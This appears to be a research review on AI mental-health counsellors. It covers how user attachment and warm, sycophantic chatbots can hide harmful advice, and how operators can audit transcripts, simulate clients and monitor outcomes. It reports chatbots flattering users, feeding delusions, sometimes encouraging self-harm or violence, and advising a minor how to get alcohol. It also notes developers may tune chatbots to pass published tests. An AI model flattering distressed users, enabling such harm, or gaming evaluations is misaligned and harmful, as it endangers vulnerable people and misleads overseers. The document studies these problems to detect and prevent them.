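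Warmth, rather than the extra training itself, appears to have made the models less accurate. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. The test questions had verifiable answers, unlike many questions in therapy, and commercial developers may train their models more carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, might preserve both qualities, but they haven't tested this.

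In the study, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models did not change significantly when users said they felt close to the model, and it narrowed when they expressed deference. So the loss of accuracy came from how the developer had trained the model, and it grew with users' sadness but not with their declared attachment.

### Harm in long, supportive conversations

Most of these experiments used single questions or short chats, while an alliance develops over weeks. The best record of long conversations comes from people who say that a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 such people, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample of 560 by hand. The model's labels matched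 the human majority 78% of the time.

All 19 people expressed friendship or partnership with the chatbot, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest in it. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, and in 37.5% the chatbot told the user that he or his ideas had great significance. A chatbot told one user that his insight was "exactly the kind of thing" that becomes intellectual property worth billions. After a message expressing romantic interest, the conversation went on more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or the people most absorbed in the conversation may have been the ones who became romantic.

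The logs also include 69 messages about suicide or self-harm from users in these close relationships. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. When users wrote about violence towards others, the chatbot discouraged it in only 17% of cases. It encouraged their violent thoughts in a third of cases by one of the paper's counts, and in 17% by another.

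Newer models still have this problem. GPT-5, which accounted for about 12% of the messages, also showed sycophancy and delusional content, though Moore and colleagues had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that current chatbots behave in the same ways in conversations with many turns.

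The best-known legal case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had become his closest confidant and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. If the allegations are true, the relationship helped to hide the danger from the people best placed to respond.

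A single case can't show how often this happens. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many young people in similar distress used a chatbot and what happened to them, including those who got help because a chatbot urged them to. Lawyers and reporters also look for the worst outcomes, so the cases they publicise may not be typical. The 19 logs have a similar limitation, since Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs without evidence of delusions. They found that every user had bonded with the chatbot, but this can't show that a bond raises the risk, because many people who came to no harm may have bonded just as strongly.

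Sharma and colleagues sampled ordinary conversations, so their figures are closer to a rate. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This is a share of conversations with Claude, not of users, and people who return every day could account for many of them. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion was far more common in conversations about health and wellness (roughly 5%) and relationships and lifestyle (about 8%). Their count of actual harm is probably too low, since it includes only people who revealed it in the same conversation.

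### The case that agreement is not alliance

Many therapists would object that none of this evidence concerns an alliance. Bordin's concept includes agreement on goals and tasks, and real agreement requires that each party can say no. A chatbot that accepts whatever a user proposes does not negotiate. On this view, the 19 people in the logs had a strong attachment but a poor alliance, because nobody had worked out with them what the conversations were for.

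A good bond can also make it easier to challenge a client. People take criticism better from someone they believe is on their side, so a therapist they trust in this way can ask about drinking or missed homework without losing the client. The man in Flückiger and colleagues' example did not admit that he found his thought diary silly until his therapist had declined to act as the expert. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue in *Alignment Plausibility* that good psychological support often requires friction, such as refusing reassurance that would feed a client's avoidance. A counsellor with a strong alliance in this sense would have asked the woman who shops online, in the second week, whether she had been back to the supermarket.

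Trust also helps a counsellor learn of risk earlier, because people who feel safe are more likely to disclose suicidal thoughts. The logs partly support this, since users did disclose suicidal and violent thoughts. However, the responses to those disclosures were inadequate. A warm system that recognised the danger and reliably brought in a human could be safer than a plain one that nobody confides in.

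Some users ask chatbots to challenge them. *A bridge, not a destination* (Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga, 2026) analysed 7,949 comments under ten YouTube videos about AI and mental health. One of its five themes was that AI is comforting but validates too much, and it describes users who tell the chatbot to be more critical or reverse the question they ask it. The comments show that users can see through flattery, but people who comment on such videos have probably thought more than most about the faults of chatbots, so the study doesn't show that users usually do. Asking for criticism may also not fully solve the problem, because a sycophantic model may criticise only as much as it predicts the user will enjoy.

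The objection that a true alliance would include disagreement is right about the concept, but it is less reassuring when alliance is measured by questionnaire. As the thought diary example suggests, a user can score agreement highly whether she negotiated frankly or the chatbot simply accepted everything she said. An operator therefore can't use the objection to dismiss the risk of masking unless someone has checked the transcripts for disagreement.

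A sound alliance can also hide harmful advice. Suppose a counsellor and a client discuss several approaches, argue a little, and settle on one that is wrong for the client. Even without flattery, she may persist with it for months because she helped to choose it and trusts the counsellor who proposed it.

### Has anyone shown that the bond itself hides harm?

One of the three experiments by Cheng and colleagues is the clearest attempt to separate the effects of warmth and agreement. They gave 804 people an imagined conflict and one of four replies, which either endorsed the person's behaviour or didn't, in a style that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement made people surer that they were right, by about two points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. The warm style had no significant effect on either outcome, alone or combined with endorsement.

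In a companion experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI system. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, yet sycophancy influenced their judgment just as much. Those who saw the adviser as more objective were influenced more. This suggests that a user's belief that a counsellor is impartial may matter more than her fondness for it. Compatible with this, Sharma and colleagues found in a much larger sample that treating Claude as an authority was, along with attachment, one of the two factors most strongly associated with actual harm.

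However, these experiments used one warm reply to an imagined problem, which is too little to form a bond, so they cannot rule out an effect that builds up over weeks. The month-long study by Kirk and colleagues varied how much a model sought a relationship but did not test whether people became worse at spotting bad advice. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warmth and agreement tend to occur together in practice, so someone who bonds with a warm chatbot is probably also getting more agreement from it.

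The idea that the bond itself hides harmful advice is therefore an inference. Researchers have shown that agreement distorts people's judgment while raising their ratings, and that attachment and harm occur together, but not that a user with a stronger alliance is less likely to notice or report the same bad advice.

Researchers could test whether a strong bond hides bad advice by adding one step to a trial that compares warm and plain counsellors. They would first confirm that both versions questioned users' assumptions equally often. After measuring the alliance, they would have both versions give the same wrong but harmless advice. For example, the app might say that a breathing exercise works only before breakfast, having earlier said that it works at any time. They would then count how many people questioned the advice in the chat, reported it through a separate form or mentioned it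 to an interviewer. They would correct the error at the end. If 40% of people caught it with the plain version and 30% with the warm one, the trial would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Doubts raised with the counsellor should be counted separately from doubts reported to anyone else. People with a strong bond might question the counsellor more readily, as defenders of the bond expect, and still be less willing to report their doubts. The bond would then help the conversation but make the operator less likely to learn that something had gone wrong.

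## Checking advice and outcomes without relying on users' ratings

Even trained psychotherapists can miss bad advice when they play the client. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), two licensed psychotherapists held scripted conversations about suicide and substance use with an avatar running on GPT-4o. Both gave it the best possible score for avoiding harmful information. Two other psychotherapists, who only rated its answers, found problems in 7 of 24 conversations, and serious ones in 3. In one exchange, a user who claimed to be underage asked about getting alcohol for a birthday, and the avatar suggested an older sister could buy it.

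The pilot was tiny, and its two raters gave the same score in only 13 of 60 cases. But the people who talked to the avatar were professionals, and a distressed user may notice even less. An operator therefore needs evidence beyond users' ratings. Experts can rate transcripts, and simulated clients can test the system before real ones use it. The operator can also track users' symptoms and ask directly about negative effects. These last two checks still depend on users' answers, but it is easier for users to say how they are than to judge a counsellor they trust.

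### Expert ratings of transcripts

Supervisors of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) already have a standard way to judge a session, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. An expert reviews the whole session and scores each of 11 skills from 0 to 6, including setting an agenda, understanding the client, collaborating and setting homework. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence.

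To use the scale on an AI counsellor, an evaluator picks sessions at random and removes the product's name, the model version and anything that reveals the user's own rating. At least two experts then score each session separately. Raters may be more generous if they know the user loved a session, or harsher if they dislike chatbots. Adding some transcripts of human text counselling makes it harder for them to guess which sessions came from a machine.

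*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that used this kind of rating without the blinding. Each of 65 students with mild to moderate distress had one 30-minute session with a CBT chatbot. The chatbot averaged 38.1 points, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies. It reached 40 points, the threshold for competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions. It did better than the therapists on general skills such as empathy, but worse on specific ones such as identifying key beliefs and guiding the user towards new insights.

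The chatbot was strongest in the skills that users are most likely to notice and enjoy. If an evaluator reports only the total score, high marks for warmth can offset a failure to question the user's beliefs, so each skill needs its own score.

Experts may agree least about the skill that matters most here, guided discovery, in which a therapist asks questions that help a client examine her own beliefs. Sycophancy would show up most clearly as a lack of such questions. In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), two licensed practitioners rated short CBT sessions between language models and simulated patients, without knowing which model had played the therapist. Their agreement was 0.72 for pacing and 0.70 for homework, but only 0.23 for guided discovery, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. An evaluator can make the judgment easier by asking raters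 something more concrete, such as whether and where the counsellor questioned any of the user's assumptions.

A competence scale can also miss a single dangerous sentence in an otherwise skilful session. Huang and colleagues therefore added four yes-or-no safety labels for whether the counsellor gave a medical opinion or recommended medication, and whether it failed to address a crisis, abuse or a loss of everyday functioning. The last should apply to the woman with panic attacks who goes out less and less. But someone who read only her first session would see a kind reply and a relieved client, so raters need to read several sessions by the same user in sequence to notice that she is going out less.

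### Whether a language model can do the rating

Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Therapy Supervision* that expert review of a therapy session often takes longer than the session itself. They tested whether language models could use a scale of 60 yes-or-no items to rate recorded sessions between human therapists and people with serious mental illness. Supervisors had rated 30 of the sessions. On a measure of agreement beyond chance, two supervisors who rated the same ten sessions scored 0.71, while the researchers' chosen model scored 0.46 with the supervisors.

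The model did best when it took six items at a time, picked out the relevant passages and compared them with the criterion before giving a score. Its accuracy was 0.72 with this method and 0.61 when it handled all 60 items at once, on a measure where guessing gives 0.50. The model was small enough to run on a clinic's own computers, so transcripts need not leave the clinic. Pillai and colleagues still want a human to review its ratings.

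Models come closer to matching experts where the experts agree less with each other. In Huang and colleagues' study, a model's skill ratings correlated with the practitioners' ratings at 0.56 on average. The original study of the scale found a reliability of 0.59 among human raters. On safety, the model caught about 90% of the faults that the practitioners had marked, but its F1 score, which also counts false warnings, was only 0.55. If those figures described a single type of fault, about 60% of the model's warnings would be wrong.

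Model raters can also be too generous. In *Mind Companion* (2026), which compared only ten pairs of replies, a model gave GPT-5.2's replies an average of 6.65 and experts gave them 5.30, although both ranked the systems in the same order. An operator can therefore reasonably use a model to compare two versions of a counsellor, but not to decide whether either meets a fixed standard unless it has first checked the model's scores against experts' scores. Using several models as judges, as *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) did with four, limits any one model's influence, but they may all favour warm prose.

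Developers can also train on these ratings. Huang and colleagues rewarded a small model for high scores from their model judge, and its average skill score rose from 0.16 to 0.59 of the maximum. The practitioners' ratings rose almost as much, from 0.15 to 0.57, so the gain was not just an artefact of the judge's scoring. But the researchers left guided discovery out of the reward because the experts' ratings of it agreed too little, so a counsellor trained this way gets no direct reward for helping clients to question their beliefs. A developer that trains on one judge's scores also needs a different judge and some human raters to check the result.

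### Tests with simulated clients

Reviewers who read transcripts find faults only after real people have received the advice. Testing with a simulated client can expose some faults earlier. The most thorough published example is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. One language model plays the user, and another scores the replies of the chatbot being tested.

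The researchers created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want, such as reassurance, agreement with a distorted belief or an exclusive relationship with the chatbot. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The researchers instructed the simulated users to stay in character and try to draw out an unsafe reply without directly asking for help with self-harm, violence or crime. The scoring model rated each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including encouraging dependence and validating harmful beliefs.

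Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Testing only the first reply would have missed much of this. The study's design may explain part of the rise, because the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure and ended the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded. But healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things received replies that were far less concerning, so persistence alone does not explain the concerning replies.

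The results also show why one overall score can mislead. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally received safer replies than the other users, except when they tried to depend on the chatbot or sought help with a risky action. A buyer whose clients have the disorder should check the scores for these users in those two situations before the overall score.

Weilnhammer and colleagues then tested whether correcting one reply could change the rest of a conversation. They found the first reply with a score of at least 7, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unaltered copy of the same conversation. The improvement lasted but was small, so an operator that catches one bad reply should not assume that the rest of the conversation will be safe.

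The scoring model agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the correlation was 0.49 between the model and the clinicians and 0.41 among the clinicians. This supports using the model in place of one more clinician, but the low agreement among clinicians means that any single rating is a weak basis for a decision. Scores also depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the safest average, 1.02, when Anthropic's models played both roles. With OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, its score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the original test. Scores from two audits are therefore comparable only if the same models filled these roles.

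Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok, and developers have since released newer models than the nine in the study. The method can still be used on those models, but operators should plan for its limits. The researchers tested the underlying models without the instructions, filters and memory that a finished product adds. Because the simulated users were trying to cause failures, the results are weak evidence of how often failures happen in ordinary use. Developers may also tune a chatbot to pass a published set of profiles, so evaluators should keep some profiles secret.

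A simulated client also forms no bond with the counsellor and never decides to keep a doubt to herself. Simulation can therefore test the advice, but not whether a bond keeps real clients from voicing doubts about it. An operator could still test for slow harm by running the complete product through two simulated months. For example, a client might report each week that she feels calmer and has stopped going to one more place. The counsellor would pass if it asked about her growing avoidance by the third week.

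### Routine outcome monitoring

Therapists are poor at telling which of their clients are getting worse. Hannan, Lambert and colleagues asked 40 therapists, after every session for three weeks, whether the client would leave treatment worse off than at the start. The therapists knew that about 8% of clients usually deteriorate. Lambert (2015) reports in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* that they predicted deterioration for 3 of 550 clients and were right about 1. Forty clients deteriorated. The correct prediction came from a trainee, although half the therapists were experienced professionals.

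A statistical method based on the clients' questionnaires identified 36 of the 40, while the therapists missed almost all of them. The abstract of the original study, *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), gives slightly different figures for the method: 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment.

In routine outcome monitoring, a service measures each client's symptoms at regular intervals and compares them with the expected course. Lambert's questionnaire, the OQ-45, has 45 items on symptoms, relationships and functioning at work or at home. Clients complete it in about five minutes before each session. Scores run from 0 to 180, with higher scores meaning more distress, and a change of at least 14 points is too large to be explained by measurement error.

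The expected course is based on earlier clients who began with similar scores. Suppose a man starts at 80. Earlier clients who started near 80 averaged 72 by the fourth session, and nine in ten of them scored below 88. If he scores 91 at that session, the system marks him as "not on track". His score has worsened by 11 points, so the system flags him before he meets the 14-point definition of deterioration.

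Early alarms are often wrong. *Using Early Change to Predict Outcome in Cognitive Behaviour Therapy* cites studies in which the OQ-45 caught 88% of the patients who deteriorated and classified 80% of all patients correctly. If those rates applied to the 550 clients above, the system would raise about 35 true alarms and 105 false ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm leads only to a conversation about how treatment is going, but would be much less acceptable if the service responded by cutting off the user's access.

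Evidence on whether alarms improve outcomes is mixed. Lambert reports that giving therapists feedback, along with tools for working out what had gone wrong, reduced deterioration among off-track clients from 20.1% to 5.5% and raised the share with a good outcome from 22.3% to 55.5%. These figures come from his own research group's studies, mostly at one university counselling centre, and he is a partner in the company that sells the system.

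De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found much smaller benefits. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations on average, and by 0.17 among off-track patients. With feedback, 20.9% of patients dropped out, compared with 24.5% without it. Symptoms worsened in 4.6% of patients with feedback and 5.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. These deterioration rates cover all patients, so they can't be compared directly with Lambert's, which cover only those already off track.

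What the therapist received with the score made a considerable difference for off-track patients.

| Feedback to the therapist | Improvement in off-track patients (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0.04 |
| Scores compared with an expected course | 0.12 |
| The same, with tools for finding and solving the problem | 0.36 |

An alarm is therefore of little use unless somebody knows how to respond to it. A later review, *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024), adds that alarms without instructions can demoralise clinicians, and that feedback seems to help less in very severe illness. The 2021 analysis also suggests that the questionnaires may overstate the benefit of feedback. The average benefit was 0.19 standard deviations when researchers measured the outcome with the same questionnaire used for feedback, but only 0.08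 when they used a separate one.

An AI counsellor can easily prompt users to complete a questionnaire every week, but such monitoring after release remains rare, according to Williams and colleagues in *Alignment Plausibility*. An operator that adopts it has to solve several problems that clinics face to a lesser degree. The first is choosing whose data to use to set the expected course of users' scores. If the operator uses data from its own users and the counsellor makes most of them slightly worse, slow decline will look normal and few users will be flagged. The operator should base the expected course on people in an effective treatment, or at least compare its own users' course with theirs.

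Users can also stop using an app without saying why. Clinic staff notice a missed appointment, but an app's operator may assume that a silent user no longer needs help. If a user misses two questionnaires in a row, the operator should send a message from outside the chat, especially if the last score had worsened.

Finally, the questions have to cover daily life as well as symptoms. The woman who avoids supermarkets may truthfully report fewer panic attacks because she no longer goes where she used to have them. A questionnaire limited to anxiety could show her improving for weeks. Questions about work, travel and seeing other people would be more likely to reveal her avoidance.

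### Questionnaires on negative effects

Some harms do not appear in symptom scores. A user may come to depend on the counsellor, feel ashamed of failing at its exercises or lose hope that anything can help. Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues developed the Negative Effects Questionnaire to find such effects, using answers from 653 people who had been in treatment (*Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, 2016). It has 32 items in six groups: symptoms, quality of the treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and failure. For each item, people say whether it happened, how badly it affected them, and whether the treatment or something else probably caused it.

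Asking users about negative effects can reveal problems they don't flag themselves. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to one of two AI counsellors or a waiting list. The conversations stayed encrypted on users' devices, so the researchers could not read them. Users could flag any inappropriate reply for a psychologist to review, but nobody did. Yet when 45 people later completed a 20-item version of the questionnaire, 76% reported at least one negative effect and 69% blamed the treatment, even though their satisfaction was high.

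Those answers don't necessarily mean that the counsellors did anything wrong. Anxiety treatment often involves facing what one fears, which is unpleasant at the time. In *Efficacy of internet-delivered acceptance and commitment therapy for severe health anxiety*, 79% of patients in the therapy group blamed the treatment for at least one negative effect, compared with 46% in an online discussion forum. But nobody in the therapy group met the trial's definition of worsened symptoms, while 5 of 43 people in the forum did. An operator that tried to reduce the number of negative effects could remove the most useful exercises.

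How patients are asked about negative effects also affects how many report them. In *Affect-Focused Psychodynamic Internet-Based Therapy for Adolescent Depression*, 6 of 34 patients (18%) described a negative effect when asked an open question. In *Introducing and Evaluating the Effectiveness of Online Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, a study of gambling treatment, 20 of 30 patients reported at least one on a checklist. The gambling patients also rated their satisfaction at 27.9 out of 32. *Treatment Without Cost?* notes that researchers have no agreed way to define or measure negative effects in internet treatment, so a service cannot judge its own figure by comparing it with a published one. It can compare two versions of its counsellor, or the same version over time, if it keeps the questions the same.

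For an AI counsellor, the dependency items deserve particular attention because alliance questionnaires have no similar items. Answers to the question about causes need more caution, because a user who trusts her counsellor may blame her growing isolation on her job or her sister. The operator should count every serious negative effect, whatever the user thinks caused it, and have someone read the conversations of users who report one.

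### A test for masking

An operator can combine expert ratings, alliance scores and complaints to check whether harm is more likely to go unreported when the alliance is strong. The operator randomly samples conversations from users who have completed an alliance questionnaire. Experts identify which conversations contain harmful advice, without seeing the alliance scores or knowing who complained. The operator then compares how often users with high and low alliance scores had reported the harm. The figures below are invented and assume a sample of 1,000 conversations.

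| | High alliance | Low alliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, according to experts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reported by the user | 4 (10%) | 4 (40%) | 8 |
| Not reported | 36 | 6 | 42 |

Users complain about 8 of the 50 harmful conversations, 4 in each group. Of the 42 that draw no complaint, 36 are in the high-alliance group. Harm is therefore four times as common among users with a high alliance, but someone who saw only the complaints would think it was equally common in both groups.

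Complaint rates can mislead even more. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 conversations came from high-alliance users. Experts would then have found harm in 5.7% of those conversations and 3.3% of the others, but users would have complained about 0.6% of the high-alliance conversations and 1.3% of the others. Judged by complaints, the low-alliance conversations would look more than twice as dangerous.

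The important comparison is between the 10% and the 40%, but both figures are rough because there were so few harmful conversations. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 4% to 23% and from about 17% to 69%, so the operator of a real service would want several times as many cases. The operator should also compare similar kinds of harm. If the high-alliance users mostly received subtle bad advice and the others received obvious errors, the others would report more regardless of how they felt about the counsellor. A clear result would be enough to show that complaints are a poor guide to the safety of the service, but the operator would need an experiment to prove that the bond itself kept people quiet.

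### How many conversations to read

A random sample with no faults can still leave many faulty conversations undetected. If 1% of all conversations were faulty, reviewers who read 300 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding no faults (0.99 to the power of 300). A clean sample of that size is therefore compatible with a fault rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 1,000 faulty conversations a month in a service that handles 100,000.

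To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare fault, one that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, reviewers need to read about 3,000 conversations. If they read 300, they would miss it about three times in four. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only 70%, they need to read about 4,300 conversations for the same 95% chance. The sample should be spread across users, because many conversations from the same few people add less information than the same number from different people.

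Reviewers can find a fault with far fewer reviews if they search the conversations where it is most likely to occur. Suppose that highly attached users account for 2% of conversations, and that the counsellor encourages avoidance in 5% of those conversations and never in others. The fault then occurs in one in 1,000 conversations overall. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, reviewers would need to read about 3,000 conversations chosen at random, but only about 60 from highly attached users. Reviewers can use alliance and dependency scores to identify the users who are least likely to complain. The operator still needs a random sample as well, because a targeted one cannot show how common a fault is across the service or find faults among users outside the targeted group.

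### Why most flags are false

Software can scan every conversation and flag those that suggest a risk, such as suicidal thoughts. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, 0.5% of which involve someone at risk. Its software flags 90% of the conversations with a risk (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 98% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Risk present | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
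| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |

The software produces 450 true flags and 1,990 false ones, so only 18% of its flags are right. Conversations without a risk are so common that a 2% error rate among them produces more flags than there are true cases. Reviewers who see four false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss flags too quickly. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would find 45 more people at risk but increase the share of correct flags only to 20%. Raising the specificity to 99% would halve the false flags and increase that share to 31%.

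The 50 missed conversations are harder to find, because they make up only about one in 1,950 of the unflagged ones. Reviewers would have to read about 5,800 unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It takes much less work to run simulated clients with a known risk through the system and count how many it flags. This will probably overestimate the share of real cases the system catches, since a simulated client may state her intentions more plainly than a frightened person would.

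Software that scores one conversation at a time is also unlikely to detect slow harm. Williams and colleagues point out that current safeguards concentrate on crises such as suicide, and would not flag dependency or avoidance that builds up over months. The woman with panic attacks may never have written an alarming message. To flag her, the software would have to compare her messages from the first week with those from the eighth.

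## How attachment to an AI counsellor can weaken outside oversight

People outside the conversation can also notice that an AI counsellor is doing harm. The woman who avoids supermarkets has a sister who worries about her and a doctor who could ask why she no longer goes to the office. The developer can replace a faulty model, and a health service or regulator can reject the product. An attached user may tell family and clinicians less, resist the developer's changes, and give the high ratings that reassure buyers and regulators. Researchers have measured some of these behaviours but have seldom tested whether attachment caused them.

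### Clients who don't tell their therapists

Many clients who use AI for their mental health don't tell their therapists, though the share varies between surveys. Most of the Belgian students who had been in treatment had not told their therapist, but some may have finished treatment before they started using a chatbot.

In 2026, the European therapy platform It's Complicated surveyed 300 therapists and 324 clients and prospective clients. In *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI*, Balick (2026) writes in the headline that six in ten clients who use AI haven't told their therapist, but in the text that six in ten have. The share who haven't is therefore either about 60% or about 40%. Even at 40%, many therapists would be unaware that their clients have another source of advice.

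Therapists' reports are less reassuring than they look, because one client who mentions AI is enough for a therapist to be counted. In the same survey, 72% of therapists had heard at least one client talk about using AI for mental health, up from 65% a year earlier. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* likewise reports that more than three-quarters of over 1,200 US psychologists had patients who discussed AI in therapy. Suppose every therapist has ten clients who use AI, and each client has a 12% chance of mentioning it. About 72% of therapists would then hear from at least one (1 − 0.88¹⁰), even though 88% of the clients had said nothing.

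Attachment could explain some of this silence, because a client who is attached to a chatbot may expect her therapist to disapprove of it. But she may also think it no more worth mentioning than a web search, or want privacy. Natalie Bunner, a therapist in Louisiana, told The Washington Times (2026) that friends and family had read clients' AI chats without their consent, which had damaged relationships. None of these disclosure figures separates attached clients from casual users, so we can't tell from them whether a stronger bond makes people more secretive.

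Perhaps the most common reason clients don't tell their clinicians about using AI is that nobody asks. KUOW's *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* describes an argument in JAMA Psychiatry for asking clients routinely about their use of AI. Researchers who surveyed young Americans about using AI for mental health advice also recommended this, according to *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026). A clinician could follow *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, which covers what the patient uses and why, attachment, reality and risk, and the effect on daily functioning. If most clients answer openly when asked, attachment probably wasn't the reason they hadn't mentioned it.

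Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that more than a third of psychologists whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship said these patients had some level of dependency. This figure reflects the psychologists' judgment and covers only patients whose use they knew about. Patients who kept their use to themselves may be more dependent or may hardly use a chatbot at all.

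### Less interest in human therapy

A user may also never seek human help. Dolan reports that students who used the chatbot Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. In the trial's ISRCTN entry, the researchers listed this decline among their main hypotheses and predicted that improved mental health would explain it.

Rastogi (2026) reports in *Times Are Changing* that about three in ten students in each group wanted to see a therapist at the start. After twelve weeks, that share had fallen among Kai's users, risen among students on the waiting list and stayed about the same in group therapy. Rastogi, who makes an AI writing tool, is summarising the trial second-hand and doesn't give the final percentages, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

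The innocent explanation is that Kai's users felt better and needed less help. The table shows Rastogi's account alongside the changes in average symptom scores from the companion paper by Shoshani and colleagues.

| | Change in anxiety | Change in depression | Wish to see a therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | −0.91 | −0.92 | Fell |
| Group therapy | +1.18 | −0.27 | About the same |
| Waiting list | +1.16 | +0.99 | Rose |

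Across the three groups, students' wish for therapy tracks their depression fairly well, which is what we would expect if students sought help when they felt worse. But three groups are too few to establish this, and the students in group therapy were already seeing a psychologist every week.

Improvement can't be the whole explanation if students who were still unwell also lost interest in seeing a therapist. Among Kai users who began with clinical levels of anxiety, about 42% were still above the cutoff after twelve weeks. For depression, the figure in the companion paper is more than half. Researchers could compare these students with those on the waiting list who were also still unwell. If, say, 45% of the waiting-list students wanted a therapist but only 25% of the Kai users did, Kai might be keeping people from treatment they needed. The comparison wouldn't prove this, because students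 who remain ill despite using Kai may differ from those who remain ill without it.

Stated intentions to seek care are also a poor guide to whether people make appointments. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports that the trial did not fully assess the effect on students' use of health care. The trial also excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts or a severe disorder, for whom a delay in getting care would be most dangerous.

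Two experiments with 1,175 people suggest that interest in human therapy can fall without any lasting bond. In *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI*, participants described a personal challenge and then talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which acted as a psychotherapist and practical problem-solver for some and as a neutral interviewer for the others. People who talked to the "psychotherapist" felt better about their problem, became more willing to use AI for therapy and became less willing to see a human clinician. One conversation is hardly long enough to form an alliance, so relief or a good first impression is a likelier cause. The paper's title refers to intentions to "exclusively" seek human therapy, so some of these participants may have wanted to use both.

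Shoshani and colleagues found that very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely, and that this heavier use accounted for their larger reductions in anxiety. These students seem to have benefited, but they probably have fewer friends who would notice if Kai gave them bad advice, so an operator shouldn't rely on outsiders to protect its heaviest users.

### When a developer changes or closes the counsellor

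OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend or confidant. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Most of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed were with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

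Users' objections therefore delayed a change by about six months. They might not have stopped a safety recall, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model mainly to simplify its product. OpenAI rolled back the flattering update of April 2025 in about a day, but users had had little time to grow attached to it. A developer that corrects a fault early may face much less resistance than one that waits a year, although two episodes at one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

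The protesters' reasons also varied. OpenAI said that some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. Someone who has spent months getting a model to help with her novel has a practical complaint. When OpenAI announced the model's final retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how common the attachment was, because most users had no access to the model by then. If one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

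In February 2023, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika stopped it from taking part in erotic role play. Users described grief, and moderators of a users' forum posted links to suicide-prevention resources. The next month, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Replika is not a counselling service, and people may grieve more for a romantic partner than for a coach. But the case shows that a company can give way to attached users, and that an abrupt change can itself put them at risk.

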